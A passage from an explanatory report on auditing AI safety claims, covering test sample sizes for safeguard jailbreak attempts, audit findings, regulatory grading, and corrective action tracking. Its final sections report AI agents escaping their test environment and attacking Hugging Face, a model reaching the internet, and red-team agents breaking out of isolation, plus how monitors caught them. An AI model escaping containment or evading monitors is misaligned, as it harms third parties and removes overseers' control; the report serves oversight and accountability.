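If the developer fixes a weakness after the first successful attempt, the earlier attempts tested a different safeguard. The count has to start again with new requests, because the fix may work only on the wording that exposed the problem. It is harder to decide whether old results still apply after a whole model is retrained. The auditor should hold a dated copy of the plan, and the developer should report every batch it ran.

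### What 299 attempts can't show

Even a perfect run of 299 requests closes only gap A. The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the developer's staff typed all 299 in plain English, for example, the bound does not cover people who translate their requests or spread them over several conversations.

The attempts also have to be independent. A tester can quickly produce 300 by writing 30 requests and rewording each one ten times. If the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 attempts than 300, and the bound for 30 is 9.5%. The auditor should ask how many distinct requests the test contains, as well as how many attempts.

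Sampling requests at random from real use would narrow gap B considerably. But the developer can only sample harmful requests it has recognised, and the ones it missed may be the ones that get past the safeguard. The success rate among real attempts could also rise from under 1% to far more within a day, with no change to the safeguard, if someone posts a working method online. A sensible test plan therefore also gives skilled attackers time to search for such a method. Their work doesn't produce a rate, but finding one reliable method would matter more than several hundred failed attempts.

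### How many successes are acceptable

To illustrate gap C, suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a month. At a 1% success rate, 10 would succeed each month, and with 100,000 attempts, 1,000 would. The original 50 results are compatible with a rate of up to 5.8%, or 58 successes per 1,000 attempts.

Whether 10 successes a month is acceptable depends on what people get from them. Ten may be fine if each produces an insulting poem, but one could be too many if it gives real help with a biological weapon. The invented file gives neither the number of attempts nor the harm from a success, so nobody can use it to judge the limit, however good the test is.

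A rate per request may also be the wrong measure. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate is much less worrying if the developer closes accounts after three harmful requests and people can't easily open new ones. To close gap C, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to write down the expected number of attempts, the harm from a success, any other protections, and why the remaining harm is tolerable. Testing can supply some of the figures, but that person still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

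### Narrowing the claim or restricting the system

The invented developer could use its existing file to publish a narrower claim today: "None of 50 test requests got past the safeguard. For requests like these, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to 5.8%." This claim needs no new test, and it removes gap A because it doesn't go beyond what 50 attempts can support. It still needs a description of the requests so that readers can judge how closely they resemble real misuse.

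A developer can also narrow a claim until it is useless. "None of our 50 tests succeeded" is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the safeguard works. The correction has to be as prominent as the original claim. The developer needs to tell anyone who relied on the figure of 1 in 100, such as a customer or an internal release committee, that it has changed to 5.8%, because this may change their decisions.

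If the possible harm is serious, the developer may have to restrict the system before correcting the claim, because a correction alone doesn't protect anyone. A regulator can require this without proving that the system is dangerous, as the NRC did with the Maine Yankee nuclear plant. In January 1996 it limited the plant's power, partly because the company had not demonstrated that its computer code would reliably calculate how hot the fuel's casing would get after certain pipe breaks. The NRC did not have to show that the fuel would overheat, because the company was responsible for showing that its calculation could be trusted.

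Restrictions can be excessive. Imbro reports that some plants had needlessly shut down or reduced power because of documentation problems. The survey team thought that missing paperwork alone was no reason to declare a system unfit for use if engineers reasonably expected it to work, based for instance on its operating history or a simplified calculation. But engineers could rely on that judgement only for a limited time, which had to be shorter for more important systems.

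This is also a good rule for AI, although a new model has little operating history to rely on. For the invented safeguard, the developer might limit access to customers whose identity it has checked. If that cut harmful attempts from 1,000 a month to 50, even a success rate of 5.8% would mean about three successes a month instead of 58. The developer would need evidence that the restriction had this effect. It would also need to set a date for finishing the larger test, because without one the temporary restriction can become permanent and the test may never be finished.

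### Putting a number on the whole argument

The upper bound covers only one step of an argument. A similar figure for the whole argument would help the people who decide on a release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to produce one with Assurance 2.0, the method reviewers later used on DeepMind's safety case. They worked on part of an inability argument about cyber risk.

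The content of a claim is distinct from how much confidence it deserves. A forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20 can say "sunny tomorrow" with 95% confidence. A developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with more. For example, the 50 invented attempts support "below 5.8%" with 95% confidence, but "below 1%" with only about 40%.

For a whole argument, the method assigns a probability to each component and combines them. One way is to multiply them, which assumes that they are independent. The other is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a minimum even if the components are related. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% overall, each needed about 99.3%:

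- Multiplying: 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.
- Adding doubts: 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.

If each component had only 95%, multiplying would give about 70% for the fragment. A full safety case has many more parts, and with 50 components at 99.3% each, the product is again about 70%. Also, 95% is not a demanding target when the harm is a catastrophe.

If two independent arguments support the same claim and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 1%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments might help in this way. But truly independent arguments are hard to find. For example, most of DeepMind's tests of situational awareness shared one obstacle, so a single mistake about it could have affected all of those tests.

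Each component also needs a probability. Tests can supply some of these, but others, such as the probability that experts have thought of every danger, require judgement. Barrett and colleagues propose using several language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. They argue that the results would be reproducible and possibly more transparent. Reproducibility would let an auditor rerun the procedure and check whether the developer had reported it honestly. But reproducible estimates can still be inaccurate, because models trained on similar text may share a blind spot and agree on the same wrong number every time.

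Older industries sometimes avoid the problem with standards such as ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics, which specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. A developer who follows the standard can rely on the probabilities behind it. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide how much work is enough.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, and they leave open whether anyone can reach the levels that the worst harms would require. They still recommend trying, mainly because it shows which doubts matter most and leads to better safety cases. That is probably the best use for the numbers. If an auditor learns that one component, at 80% confidence, is lowering confidence in the whole argument, the developer knows where to work next, even if the true figure is 70% or 90%.

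A single number is a much weaker basis for approving a release. In the invented case, someone might multiply the 95% from the statistical test by a guess of 90% that the test requests resemble real misuse, and report 86%. A reader couldn't tell that the 95% came from 299 attempts and the 90% from a conversation. The total would also leave out Gap C, because how much harm to accept is not a question of probability.

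A risk calculation leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of. The Nimrod safety case could have given every hazard on its list a probability and multiplied them all correctly, and the result would still not have revealed the hazards missing from the list.

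## Writing and grading the finding

By this stage, the auditor knows which steps of the argument lack a reason and may also have test results. The written finding must show the developer exactly what is wrong and include enough detail for a stranger to check it.

Auditors of US government programmes follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits on behalf of Congress. The rules on performance audits, in GAO's *Requirements*, divide a finding into four parts:

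- Criterion: what ought to be the case, according to a law, contract, standard or benchmark.
- Condition: what the auditor found.
- Cause: why the condition differs from the criterion.
- Effect: the actual or potential consequence of the difference.

An auditor develops only the parts of a finding that the purpose of the audit requires. If a regulator asked only whether a claim had support, the criterion and the condition would be enough. But the cause of a missing derivation is usually worth finding, because a developer who doesn't know why it is missing will probably supply that one derivation and publish the next claim without one.

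### Gap A, written badly and then well

Suppose that the invented developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and that its safeguard is part of its case for releasing the model. A hurried auditor might write this about the 50 attempts:

> The developer's testing was inadequate. The developer's claim that the safeguard stops nearly all harmful requests is not credible, and it should run more tests.

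A sound version of the same finding, also invented, would be:

- Criterion: the Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, so a test must support the conclusion that the developer draws from it.
- Condition: the developer published the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get past the safeguard. Its file contains 50 attempts, none successful, and no reason for that number. The auditor found no reason in the test script either, and two engineers, interviewed separately, knew of none. The 95% upper bound from 50 failed attempts is 5.8%.
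- Cause: the developer's release checklist has a box for test results but none for the reason behind the number of attempts. Both engineers followed the checklist.
- Effect: nobody can rely on the figure of 1 in 100. The auditor has no evidence that the true rate is above 1 in 100.

The hurried version gives no criterion, so the developer can reply that it considers its testing adequate, and the auditor has no answer. It also replaces the published figure with "nearly all", which could mean 95%. The evidence supports a claim close to that, roughly 94%, so the rewording makes the finding harder to defend.

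Writing "not credible" is a worse mistake, because most readers will take it to mean that the claim is false. The sound version gives the places the auditor looked and ends with what the auditor doesn't know. "No reason exists" would be a claim about every document and memory in the company, which the auditor couldn't support.

The cause needs its own evidence. GAO suggests checking whether the evidence convincingly shows that the stated cause was the key factor. The auditor can cite the checklist, which anyone can read, but "carelessness" would be a guess about the engineers. If the auditor hadn't found the checklist, they should have recorded the cause as "not established".

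The hurried version also prescribes more tests. The developer could narrow the claim instead, so the auditor should describe the shortfall and leave the choice of fix for the corrective action plan.

### What financial auditors do when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have long needed separate words for "this is wrong" and "we couldn't tell". Their international standard for this is ISA 705, *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). An auditor normally gives an opinion that a company's accounts are fair as a whole. ISA 705 covers cases in which the auditor can't say that without reservation.

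The type of opinion depends on what the auditor knows and whether the problem is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, it isn't confined to particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. IAASA's Irish version, *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), has the same definition.

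| What the auditor knows | Serious but confined | Serious and pervasive | Nearest equivalent for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion | The claim is false |
| There is too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion | The claim is unsupported |

Both rows contain a qualified opinion, in which the auditor approves the accounts "except for the effects of" the problem if they are wrong, or "except for the possible effects" if evidence is missing. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, explains why, and claims only to have been engaged to audit the accounts, not to have audited them.

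The standard also rules out "subject to" in a qualified opinion because the phrase isn't clear or forceful enough. An AI auditor should avoid it for the same reason. "The claim holds, subject to further testing" sounds as if the claim has been approved and only formalities remain.

The invented claim of 1 in 100 calls for the equivalent of a disclaimer of opinion, since it rests entirely on 50 results that can't support it. If a realistic test of 299 requests produced 20 successes, the auditor would have good evidence that the claim was false and would issue the equivalent of an adverse opinion.

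The comparison is loose, though, because a disclaimer describes what the auditor knows, while "unsupported" describes what the developer has recorded. Under ISA 705, being unable to perform a procedure does not count as a limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence another way. An AI auditor might run a large, realistic test and find that the claim is true even though the developer has recorded no derivation for it. METR took a similar position in May 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but did not agree that Anthropic's report adequately supported it. No single type of audit opinion expresses both findings, so a safety auditor should give separate verdicts on the derivation and on the claim.

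A missing document can also be an error in itself. If accounts omit a disclosure that the rules require, ISA 705 treats them as misstated, even if everything they state is true. Similarly, if a criterion requires a written justification, an empty file is good evidence of a breach. The auditor of the invented safeguard can be certain that the developer broke the documentation rule without knowing whether the safeguard works.

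Financial auditors also judge the accounts as a whole. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on them is not allowed to give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report under the same accounting rules. Safety claims come in dozens, and a developer may fairly want to know which ones passed. But if the one unsupported claim is critical to the release decision, the auditor should put it first, because a long list of supported claims can make the system look safer than it is.

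### How two inspectorates grade what they find

Audit opinions distinguish false claims from unsupported ones, but they show only roughly how much a problem matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades each finding by the risk it adds.

An issue must first pass two tests, according to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The plant's operator must have failed to meet a requirement or standard, and must have been reasonably able to foresee and correct the cause. Inspectors then set aside minor issues, which do not become findings, although the operator still has to comply with the rules.

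Each remaining finding gets a colour. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines the colours partly by the increase in core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor core:

- Green: an increase of up to 1 in a million.
- White: above that, up to 1 in 100,000.
- Yellow: above that, up to 1 in 10,000.
- Red: more than 1 in 10,000.

A second scale, with limits ten times lower, covers large early releases of radiation.

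The NRC distinguishes a fault in the plant from the poor performance that caused it. If a pump fails because the operator never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, the finding is about the procedure, but the added risk from the failed pump determines its colour. For gap A, the finding would likewise be about the release checklist, with the 50 attempts as the checklist's result. If the finding were about the 50 attempts instead, a developer could run 249 more and say it had dealt with the finding without changing the checklist.

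A finding can receive a serious grade even if no one was harmed. In a letter about a reactor that lost cooling during an outage, the NRC noted that the event had no actual safety consequence because operators restored cooling in time. It still wrote that the finding had "preliminarily been determined to be Greater Than Green".

Any grade above Green is preliminary at first because the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference before the NRC settles it. If the operator can't supply useful information within a reasonable time, the NRC decides on the best information available. An AI auditor needs the same rule, or a developer with no derivation could delay the grade indefinitely by promising to find one.

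The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, grades an inspection as a whole rather than each observation. At the end of an inspection, its investigators give the company a Form 483, which lists conditions they think may break the law, with the most significant first. The form includes a notice that these observations are not the agency's final decision. FDA staff then consider the evidence and any reply, and classify the inspection by whether it calls for no action, voluntary action or official action. For significant violations, the agency may send a warning letter, which it normally publishes.

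A Form 483 observation mostly states a condition. The warning letter adds the criterion by citing the provisions the company has violated, and often explains why the company's reply was inadequate. This lets investigators quickly report what they saw while lawyers and specialists take longer to assess its significance. But a reader who sees only the Form 483 can't easily tell a trivial observation from a dangerous one.

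FDA investigators can also fault a company for having no reason behind a number. For many years the agency's rules for medical devices required every sampling plan to have a valid statistical rationale, so a manufacturer that tested 50 devices only because it had time for 50 had broken a rule, even if every device worked. In February 2026 the FDA replaced those rules with ones based on ISO 13485, an international standard that requires a rationale for sample sizes when a manufacturer uses statistical techniques to validate a design. Gap A would be a familiar kind of observation in an FDA inspection, but an AI auditor has to derive it from a more general requirement, such as internal validity.

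### A grading rule for AI claims

Under GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, auditors assessing a weakness in an organisation's internal controls should consider the size of the possible impact, its likelihood, and the nature of the weakness, including whether it arose from fraud. For an unsupported safety claim, the likelihood is usually unknown, but the auditor can establish how much of the argument depends on the missing step and whether people are already exposed to the system. The following proposed rule uses those two facts in place of a probability. It has five grades: note, low, medium, high and critical. A note, like the NRC's minor issues, is too slight to count as a finding.

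1. Start with the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the claim were false. Begin at low for a nuisance, medium for serious harm to individuals, and high for severe harm to many people at once.
2. Take away the unsupported step and see what remains. If other evidence supports the claim, go down two grades. If only a weaker but still useful claim remains, go down one. If nothing useful remains, stay put.
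3. If people are already using the system, go up one grade.

For the invented case, suppose the developer says the worst requests its safeguard must stop are for help defrauding people, and that the model is already open to the public. The starting grade is then medium.

| Gap (invented case) | What remains without the step | Change for what remains | Change for use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
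| A, number of attempts | A weaker claim, that up to 5.8% get past | Down one | Up one | Medium |
| B, likeness to real misuse | Nothing about real misuse | None | Up one | High |
| C, acceptability of the limit | No reason to rely on the safeguard, even if the rate is below 1 in 100 | None | Up one | High |

Gap A gets the lowest grade, although it would rank first by strength of proof because anyone can check the arithmetic. Gap B is harder to measure, and if the 50 requests were unlike anything a fraudster would send, they provide no information about fraudsters. GAO says that a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for a lack of relevance.

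The grade for gap A is provisional because it assumes that the weaker claim, a limit of 5.8%, would still be useful for the release decision. The developer can't say whether it would be until someone closes gap C. If it wouldn't be, the grade for gap A rises to high.

Gap C is graded as a gap in the case for release. If the developer had published the figure without relying on it for any decision, the claim about the rate would not need a reason for the limit, and gap C's grade would drop to low.

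The grades also depend on the system. If the safeguard had to stop requests for help with biological weapons, gap A would be graded high and gaps B and C critical. If nobody were using the model yet, the original grades would fall to low for A and medium for B and C.

GAO asks auditors to weigh weaknesses both individually and together. All three gaps may come from the same checklist, which requires results but not reasons. If so, the auditor should add that the checklist probably affects other claims too, and look at a few of them, because repairing the three gaps in one file would not fix those claims.

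### Is the grade itself unsupported?

The developer could object that the auditor is doing what the finding criticises. The developer published "1 in 100" without giving a reason, and the auditor has now published a grade of "high" by counting steps whose size nobody has measured. The NRC can calculate many of its grades from a risk model of the plant, but no such model exists for the invented safeguard.

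The NRC developed a separate method for findings whose significance is hard to estimate with its quantitative tools (*Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*, 2019). An earlier version, the NRC's *Appendix M* (2012), had managers consider factors such as the effect on safety margins and on other equipment, and write down the basis for each judgement. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* warns decision-makers not to switch to this method merely because another one gave a result that seems too high or too low. Otherwise they could pick the grade first and then find a method that produces it.

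Using numbers doesn't remove judgement from the bottom of the scale, either. In 2026 the NRC revised the line between minor issues and Green findings to make screening less subjective, and it expects fewer findings of very low significance as a result. Clearer thresholds should help two inspectors reach the same answer. But, as Morgan Lewis describes, the changes also respond to a law and an executive order that required the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The position of the line therefore depends partly on how much oversight the government wants.

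The objection holds for part of the proposed rule. A derivation doesn't have to contain a probability, so each row of the table is a short derivation of its grade. The developer can dispute a specific step, for example by showing that the 50 requests came from real fraud attempts, which would answer gap B. But the rule gives no reason why public use should raise a grade by one step and not two. The auditor can't supply a good reason, because nobody has checked such grades against later accidents, and should say so in the report.

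The auditor can still limit bias by setting the grading rule before seeing the findings and by having a second person grade them without seeing the first person's grades. If the two often disagree, the categories are too vague. A rule clear enough to produce matching grades could still rank the dangers wrongly.

A wrong grade can send the developer to the wrong gap, but it doesn't affect the finding. Refusing to grade wouldn't avoid this problem, because the developer would then decide which gap to repair first and might well choose the easiest.

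## Corrective action plans, open items and closure

A developer responds to a finding with a corrective action plan, which is a written commitment to fix what the auditor found. The finding remains an open item until someone with the authority to close it does so. Someone has to track it until then.

### What the plan has to contain

A usable plan has seven parts. This example is for gap A in the invented case, where the developer did not document why 50 test attempts were enough. The people and dates are also invented.

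- Finding answered: gap A, no reason for the number of attempts.
- Cause: the release checklist asks for test results but not for the reason behind the number of attempts.
- Action: run 299 new attempts under a plan fixed in advance, and add the missing question to the checklist.
- Owner: Ruth Okafor, head of testing.
- Date: 30 April 2027.
- Interim limit on use: until gaps A and B close, only customers whose identity the developer has checked can use the model.
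- Evidence of completion: a 95% upper bound below 1%, and one other claim whose file now gives a reason for its number of attempts.

The action and the evidence of completion are different. Okafor can finish the action by making 299 attempts, whatever the result, but she meets the completion test only if the result supports the claim. If the plan had "run 299 attempts" on both lines, the developer could close the item even if the result didn't support the claim.

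The second piece of evidence shows whether the cause is gone, so it comes from a file that the finding never mentioned.

The owner should be one person with enough authority to get the work done. When a department owns an item, no one person has to explain why it is late. The interim limit is easy to forget because it doesn't fix the problem, but people can misuse the model in March and April whatever the result of Okafor's test at the end of April.

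### Who may move an item

An open item passes through a small number of states. Suppose that a regulator ordered the invented audit and decides on closure.

| State | Meaning | Who may move an item into it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | The auditor has recorded the finding | The auditor |
| Plan accepted | The plan would repair the finding if it worked | The auditor, after the developer proposes a plan |
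| Reported done | The developer believes it has met the completion test | The owner |
| Verified | Someone else has checked the evidence against the completion test | The auditor, or another assessor who had no part in the repair |
| Closed | The item needs no further work | The regulator |
| Reopened | New evidence casts doubt on a closed item | The auditor or the regulator; anyone may ask for it |

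An item that fails verification goes back to "plan accepted" if the same plan can still work, and to "raised" if it needs a new one. A reopened item keeps its number and history so readers can see that an earlier repair failed.

Verification and closure are separate steps because closing an item involves more than checking a result. An assessor can verify that a test produced a bound below 1%, but whoever closes the item also has to consider whether the cause is gone, whether other items depend on this one, and whether the interim limit can end. Where no regulator is involved, a board committee could make that decision. Neither the item's owner nor anyone whose bonus depends on the release should make it.

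### Four systems that already do this

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tracks open items in its Generic Design Assessment, a review of a reactor design before construction at a particular site. When ONR finds a significant shortfall, the company behind the design submits a resolution plan that describes the work, the documents it will deliver and the timetable. ONR publishes the plan and decides when to close the item.

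In December 2011, ONR gave interim acceptance to two reactor designs that still had open issues. EDF and Areva's EPR had 31, and Westinghouse's AP1000 had 51. ONR would not allow construction of the safety-related parts of either reactor until the designers had resolved these issues. EDF and Areva finished in a year. Westinghouse stopped work because it had no British customer. Its issues stayed open while work was stopped, and it received final acceptance only in March 2017.

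ONR carries less serious points forward as "assessment findings", which the plant's future operator must resolve during detailed design, construction or commissioning. This is sensible when the answer depends on a site that nobody has chosen yet, though it also moves the work to a company that may not have existed when ONR raised the point. An AI developer might similarly leave some questions to the businesses that build on its model, but each business needs to receive them and accept responsibility for them before the developer removes them from its own list.

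Medical device manufacturers work under ISO 13485, the quality standard on which the FDA now bases its rules. When something falls short of a requirement, the manufacturer must find the cause, decide whether it needs to act to prevent a recurrence, and plan and document the action. It must then check that the action doesn't make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. The manufacturer must act "without undue delay" and in proportion to the effects of the problem, but the standard doesn't set a number of days.

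The check for new harm is worth copying because a developer that tightens its safeguard after a failed test may start refusing legitimate requests, such as one from a bank employee who asks how a fraud works in order to stop it.

The manufacturer does most of this itself, and the FDA looks at the records later. But if the FDA has sent a warning letter, its policy is to issue a close-out letter only after the company has made the corrections and the FDA has verified them. A company's promise to make the corrections, or its statement that it has made them, is not enough.

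US federal agencies record security weaknesses in a Plan of Action and Milestones. A 2001 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget specified the plan's columns, including the weakness, the responsible office, the resources needed, the milestones and the scheduled completion date. The agency may not change the scheduled completion date once it is recorded. If the work is late, the agency records the change in another column, so the original date stays visible.

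FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, sets deadlines by severity. Under its long-standing rules, a provider has 30 days from discovery to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. In 2025 FedRAMP published a newer standard, which bases the target on how much harm a flaw could do, how likely it is to be exploitable, and whether it is reachable from the internet. The target for the worst flaws is a few days. FedRAMP has been phasing in the new standard, and during the transition the deadline for a flaw depends on which rules the provider works under.

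A provider under the older rules can also get more time by asking for a lower risk rating if other protections reduce the danger. This is reasonable, and the interim limit in the invented plan rests on the same idea. But it also gives a provider that is about to miss a deadline a reason to claim the flaw is less serious than first rated. A tracker should therefore keep the original rating next to the current one, as it does with dates.

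The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, relies on the threat of publicity to get firms to fix problems. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. Otherwise, it can publish them. Its staff consider whether the firm has made a relevant, well-designed change, put it into effect, and can show that it works.

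The PCAOB's process can take much longer than 12 months. In October 2011 the Board released its criticisms of Deloitte from a report issued in May 2008, almost three and a half years earlier. The firm first has a year to fix the problem, and then the Board has to judge the fix.

| System | Deadline | Who decides that the repair is good enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Generic Design Assessment | The timetable in the resolution plan | ONR | No final acceptance of the design |
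| Medical devices | "Without undue delay" | The manufacturer; the FDA after a warning letter | The warning letter stays open, and the FDA may take further action |
| FedRAMP | 30, 90 or 180 days under the older rules | The provider, with later checks by an outside assessor | Closer supervision, and eventually loss of authorisation |
| PCAOB | 12 months from the report | The Board | The Board can publish the criticisms |

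All four have leverage because they control something the company wants. ONR's is the strongest because the designer can't build without its approval. The PCAOB's is easier to use because a regulator can publish a criticism without licensing power, and the firm has an incentive to fix the problem during the year the criticism stays private. But a year is too long for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then and its customers would have relied on the unsupported claim throughout. A shorter private period could work for a missing derivation if nobody faces serious harm in the meantime. Otherwise, customers should hear about the gap at once.

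FedRAMP's fixed deadlines suit software flaws better than missing reasoning. A provider can often install a patch within 30 days, but a good test of a safeguard may take longer to plan, and a hard deadline would reward developers for writing a quick justification. A fixed deadline would work better for imposing interim limits on the system. For a serious gap, the developer would have to restrict the system within days and could then agree on a realistic date for the repair.

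### A tracker for the three gaps

In the invented case, the auditor raised all three items on 1 March 2027 and accepted the plans on 15 March. By 3 May, the tracker looks like this:

| Item (invented case) | Owner | Evidence of completion | Original date | Current date | State on 3 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, number of attempts | Ruth Okafor, head of testing | 95% upper bound below 1%; checklist asks for the reason | 30 April | None yet | Raised again: reported done 26 April, failed verification 3 May |
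| B, likeness to real misuse | Lars Brandt, head of fraud investigations | An outside fraud specialist confirms that the test requests cover the methods seen in real cases | 31 May | 30 June | Plan accepted; date moved once because the specialist started late |
| C, acceptability of the limit | Mei Ishida, the executive who approved the release | Signed memo with expected attempts, harm per success, other protections, and why the remaining harm is tolerable | 15 April | 15 April | Verified 28 April; not yet closed |

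Item A failed because the full 299 attempts produced two successes. Okafor reported the item as done because the observed success rate of 0.7% was below the published limit. But the plan required the upper bound on that rate to be below 1%, and it is 2.1%, so the auditor can't verify the item.

Extending the same test after a disappointing result, as Okafor might suggest, would make it easier to pass. If the next 329 attempts all failed, the total would be two successes in 628, which gives a bound just under 1%. But a safeguard with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test of fixed size. If the developer stops after 299 attempts with no successes, but otherwise continues to 628 and allows two successes, the chance is about 8%, and each further extension would increase it.

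There are three honest ways forward. The first is to run a new test, which must be much larger than the last one, with the number of attempts and the permitted successes fixed in advance. All the tests below give a bound under 1% if the safeguard passes, but they differ in how likely a decent safeguard is to pass.

| Attempts (invented case) | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
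|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% |

If the true rate is 0.7%, as the failed test suggests, the claim is true, but the safeguard would pass even the largest of these tests only about four times in ten. So Okafor should look at the two requests that got through before paying for 1,693 attempts.

The second way is to improve the safeguard and restart the count with new requests. This may take the least work if both successes used the same trick.

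The third is to narrow the published claim to what the test supports, a rate of up to 2.1% for requests like these. The developer can do this at once, and item A could then close if the checklist has been repaired. But item C would have to go back to Ishida. In her memo she accepted a limit of 1%, or 10 successes a month if people make 1,000 harmful attempts. At 2.1% there could be 21, and she would have to decide whether that is tolerable. This is why the regulator has left item C at "verified" instead of closing it in April.

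The developer would do better to finish item B before running the new test, and to draw the test requests from it. Okafor ran her test before Brandt had finished checking whether the requests resembled real fraud, so even a clean result would have applied only to requests like hers. In the meantime, the interim limit stays in place. If it has cut harmful attempts to 50 a month, a 2.1% success rate means about one success a month.

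### OpenAI's August commitments

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which lists the repairs it had already made and those still underway. The document is a public statement, not a corrective action plan that an auditor accepted, so some parts of such a plan that are missing here may exist in internal documents. Setting it out as a tracker is still useful because customers and regulators have to rely on what the company publishes.

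The later reports came out separately, starting with OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. By 30 October the company had also described its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November, and a broader account of its safeguards followed on 18 November. The last column lists checks that these and other published accounts mention.

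| Commitment of 18 August | Date given | Reported status | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate risky workloads from the internet and from each other | None; work had started | Further repairs after OpenAI's own tests; training restarted on 1 October; by November, frontier training had no live internet access | OpenAI |
| Test these barriers continuously, using its own models | None | Done before the October restart; described as continuous in November | OpenAI |
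| Monitor training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools | Already in force | By 30 October, all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding agent Codex | OpenAI; METR is due to assess monitoring |
| Require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | Already in force | Repeated in November | OpenAI; METR and Transluce are due to assess alignment |
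| Hold the largest planned training run until there is more evidence | None | On hold on 18 August; frontier reinforcement learning training resumed on 1 October, after a further pause in September | OpenAI |
| Publish a technical report on the attack | "In the coming weeks" | Published on 26 August | Anyone can check |
| Describe the monitoring system in more detail | "Forthcoming" | Published by 30 October | Anyone can check |
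| Revise the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks | None | Unclear; on 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices | Nobody yet |
| Involve outside organisations | None | Agreements with four assessors; reports to come | The agreements are public; the assessments have yet to report |

OpenAI kept its promises to publish. It released the technical report, along with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), eight days after promising it. Only these promises, and none of the repairs that protect people, had anything like a future date, and no item has a named owner. OpenAI did set one measurable target, an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

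To test the expanded monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the engineers had studied that incident before they expanded the system. The replay also doesn't measure the target exactly, because its 30 minutes start at the escape, while the target starts when the monitors flag a concern.

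An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody had designed the system around it. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a member of staff started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one success can't show how often the monitors miss something. If they missed an incident and nobody noticed it another way, it wouldn't appear in any of OpenAI's reports.

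The same incident counts against the isolation item in the first row of the table. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had put more controls in place to keep risky workloads off the internet. A month later, one of those workloads reached it. In a tracker with the states defined above, the isolation item would have gone back to "plan accepted" in September, or to "reopened" if the company had already closed it. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had claimed only to have started the work. Without a date or a completion test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the repair had failed or was still unfinished in September.

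OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of its own agents try to break out. They succeeded, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This was a much harder test than the replay, and the company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. But outsiders read about it three weeks after training restarted, when OpenAI had already tested the repair, judged it sufficient and ended its own interim limit.

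OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This wording does not rule out routes that take some effort. An auditor would ask about those, since the agents in July had been persistent.

Outsiders can easily check one repair from these tests. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. The developers had already corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, but they did not release a new version at the time. People who used the released versions remained unprotected for more than half a year after the code was repaired. A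 completion test should therefore check whether the repair has reached the system that people use.

### The METR and Redwood pilot review

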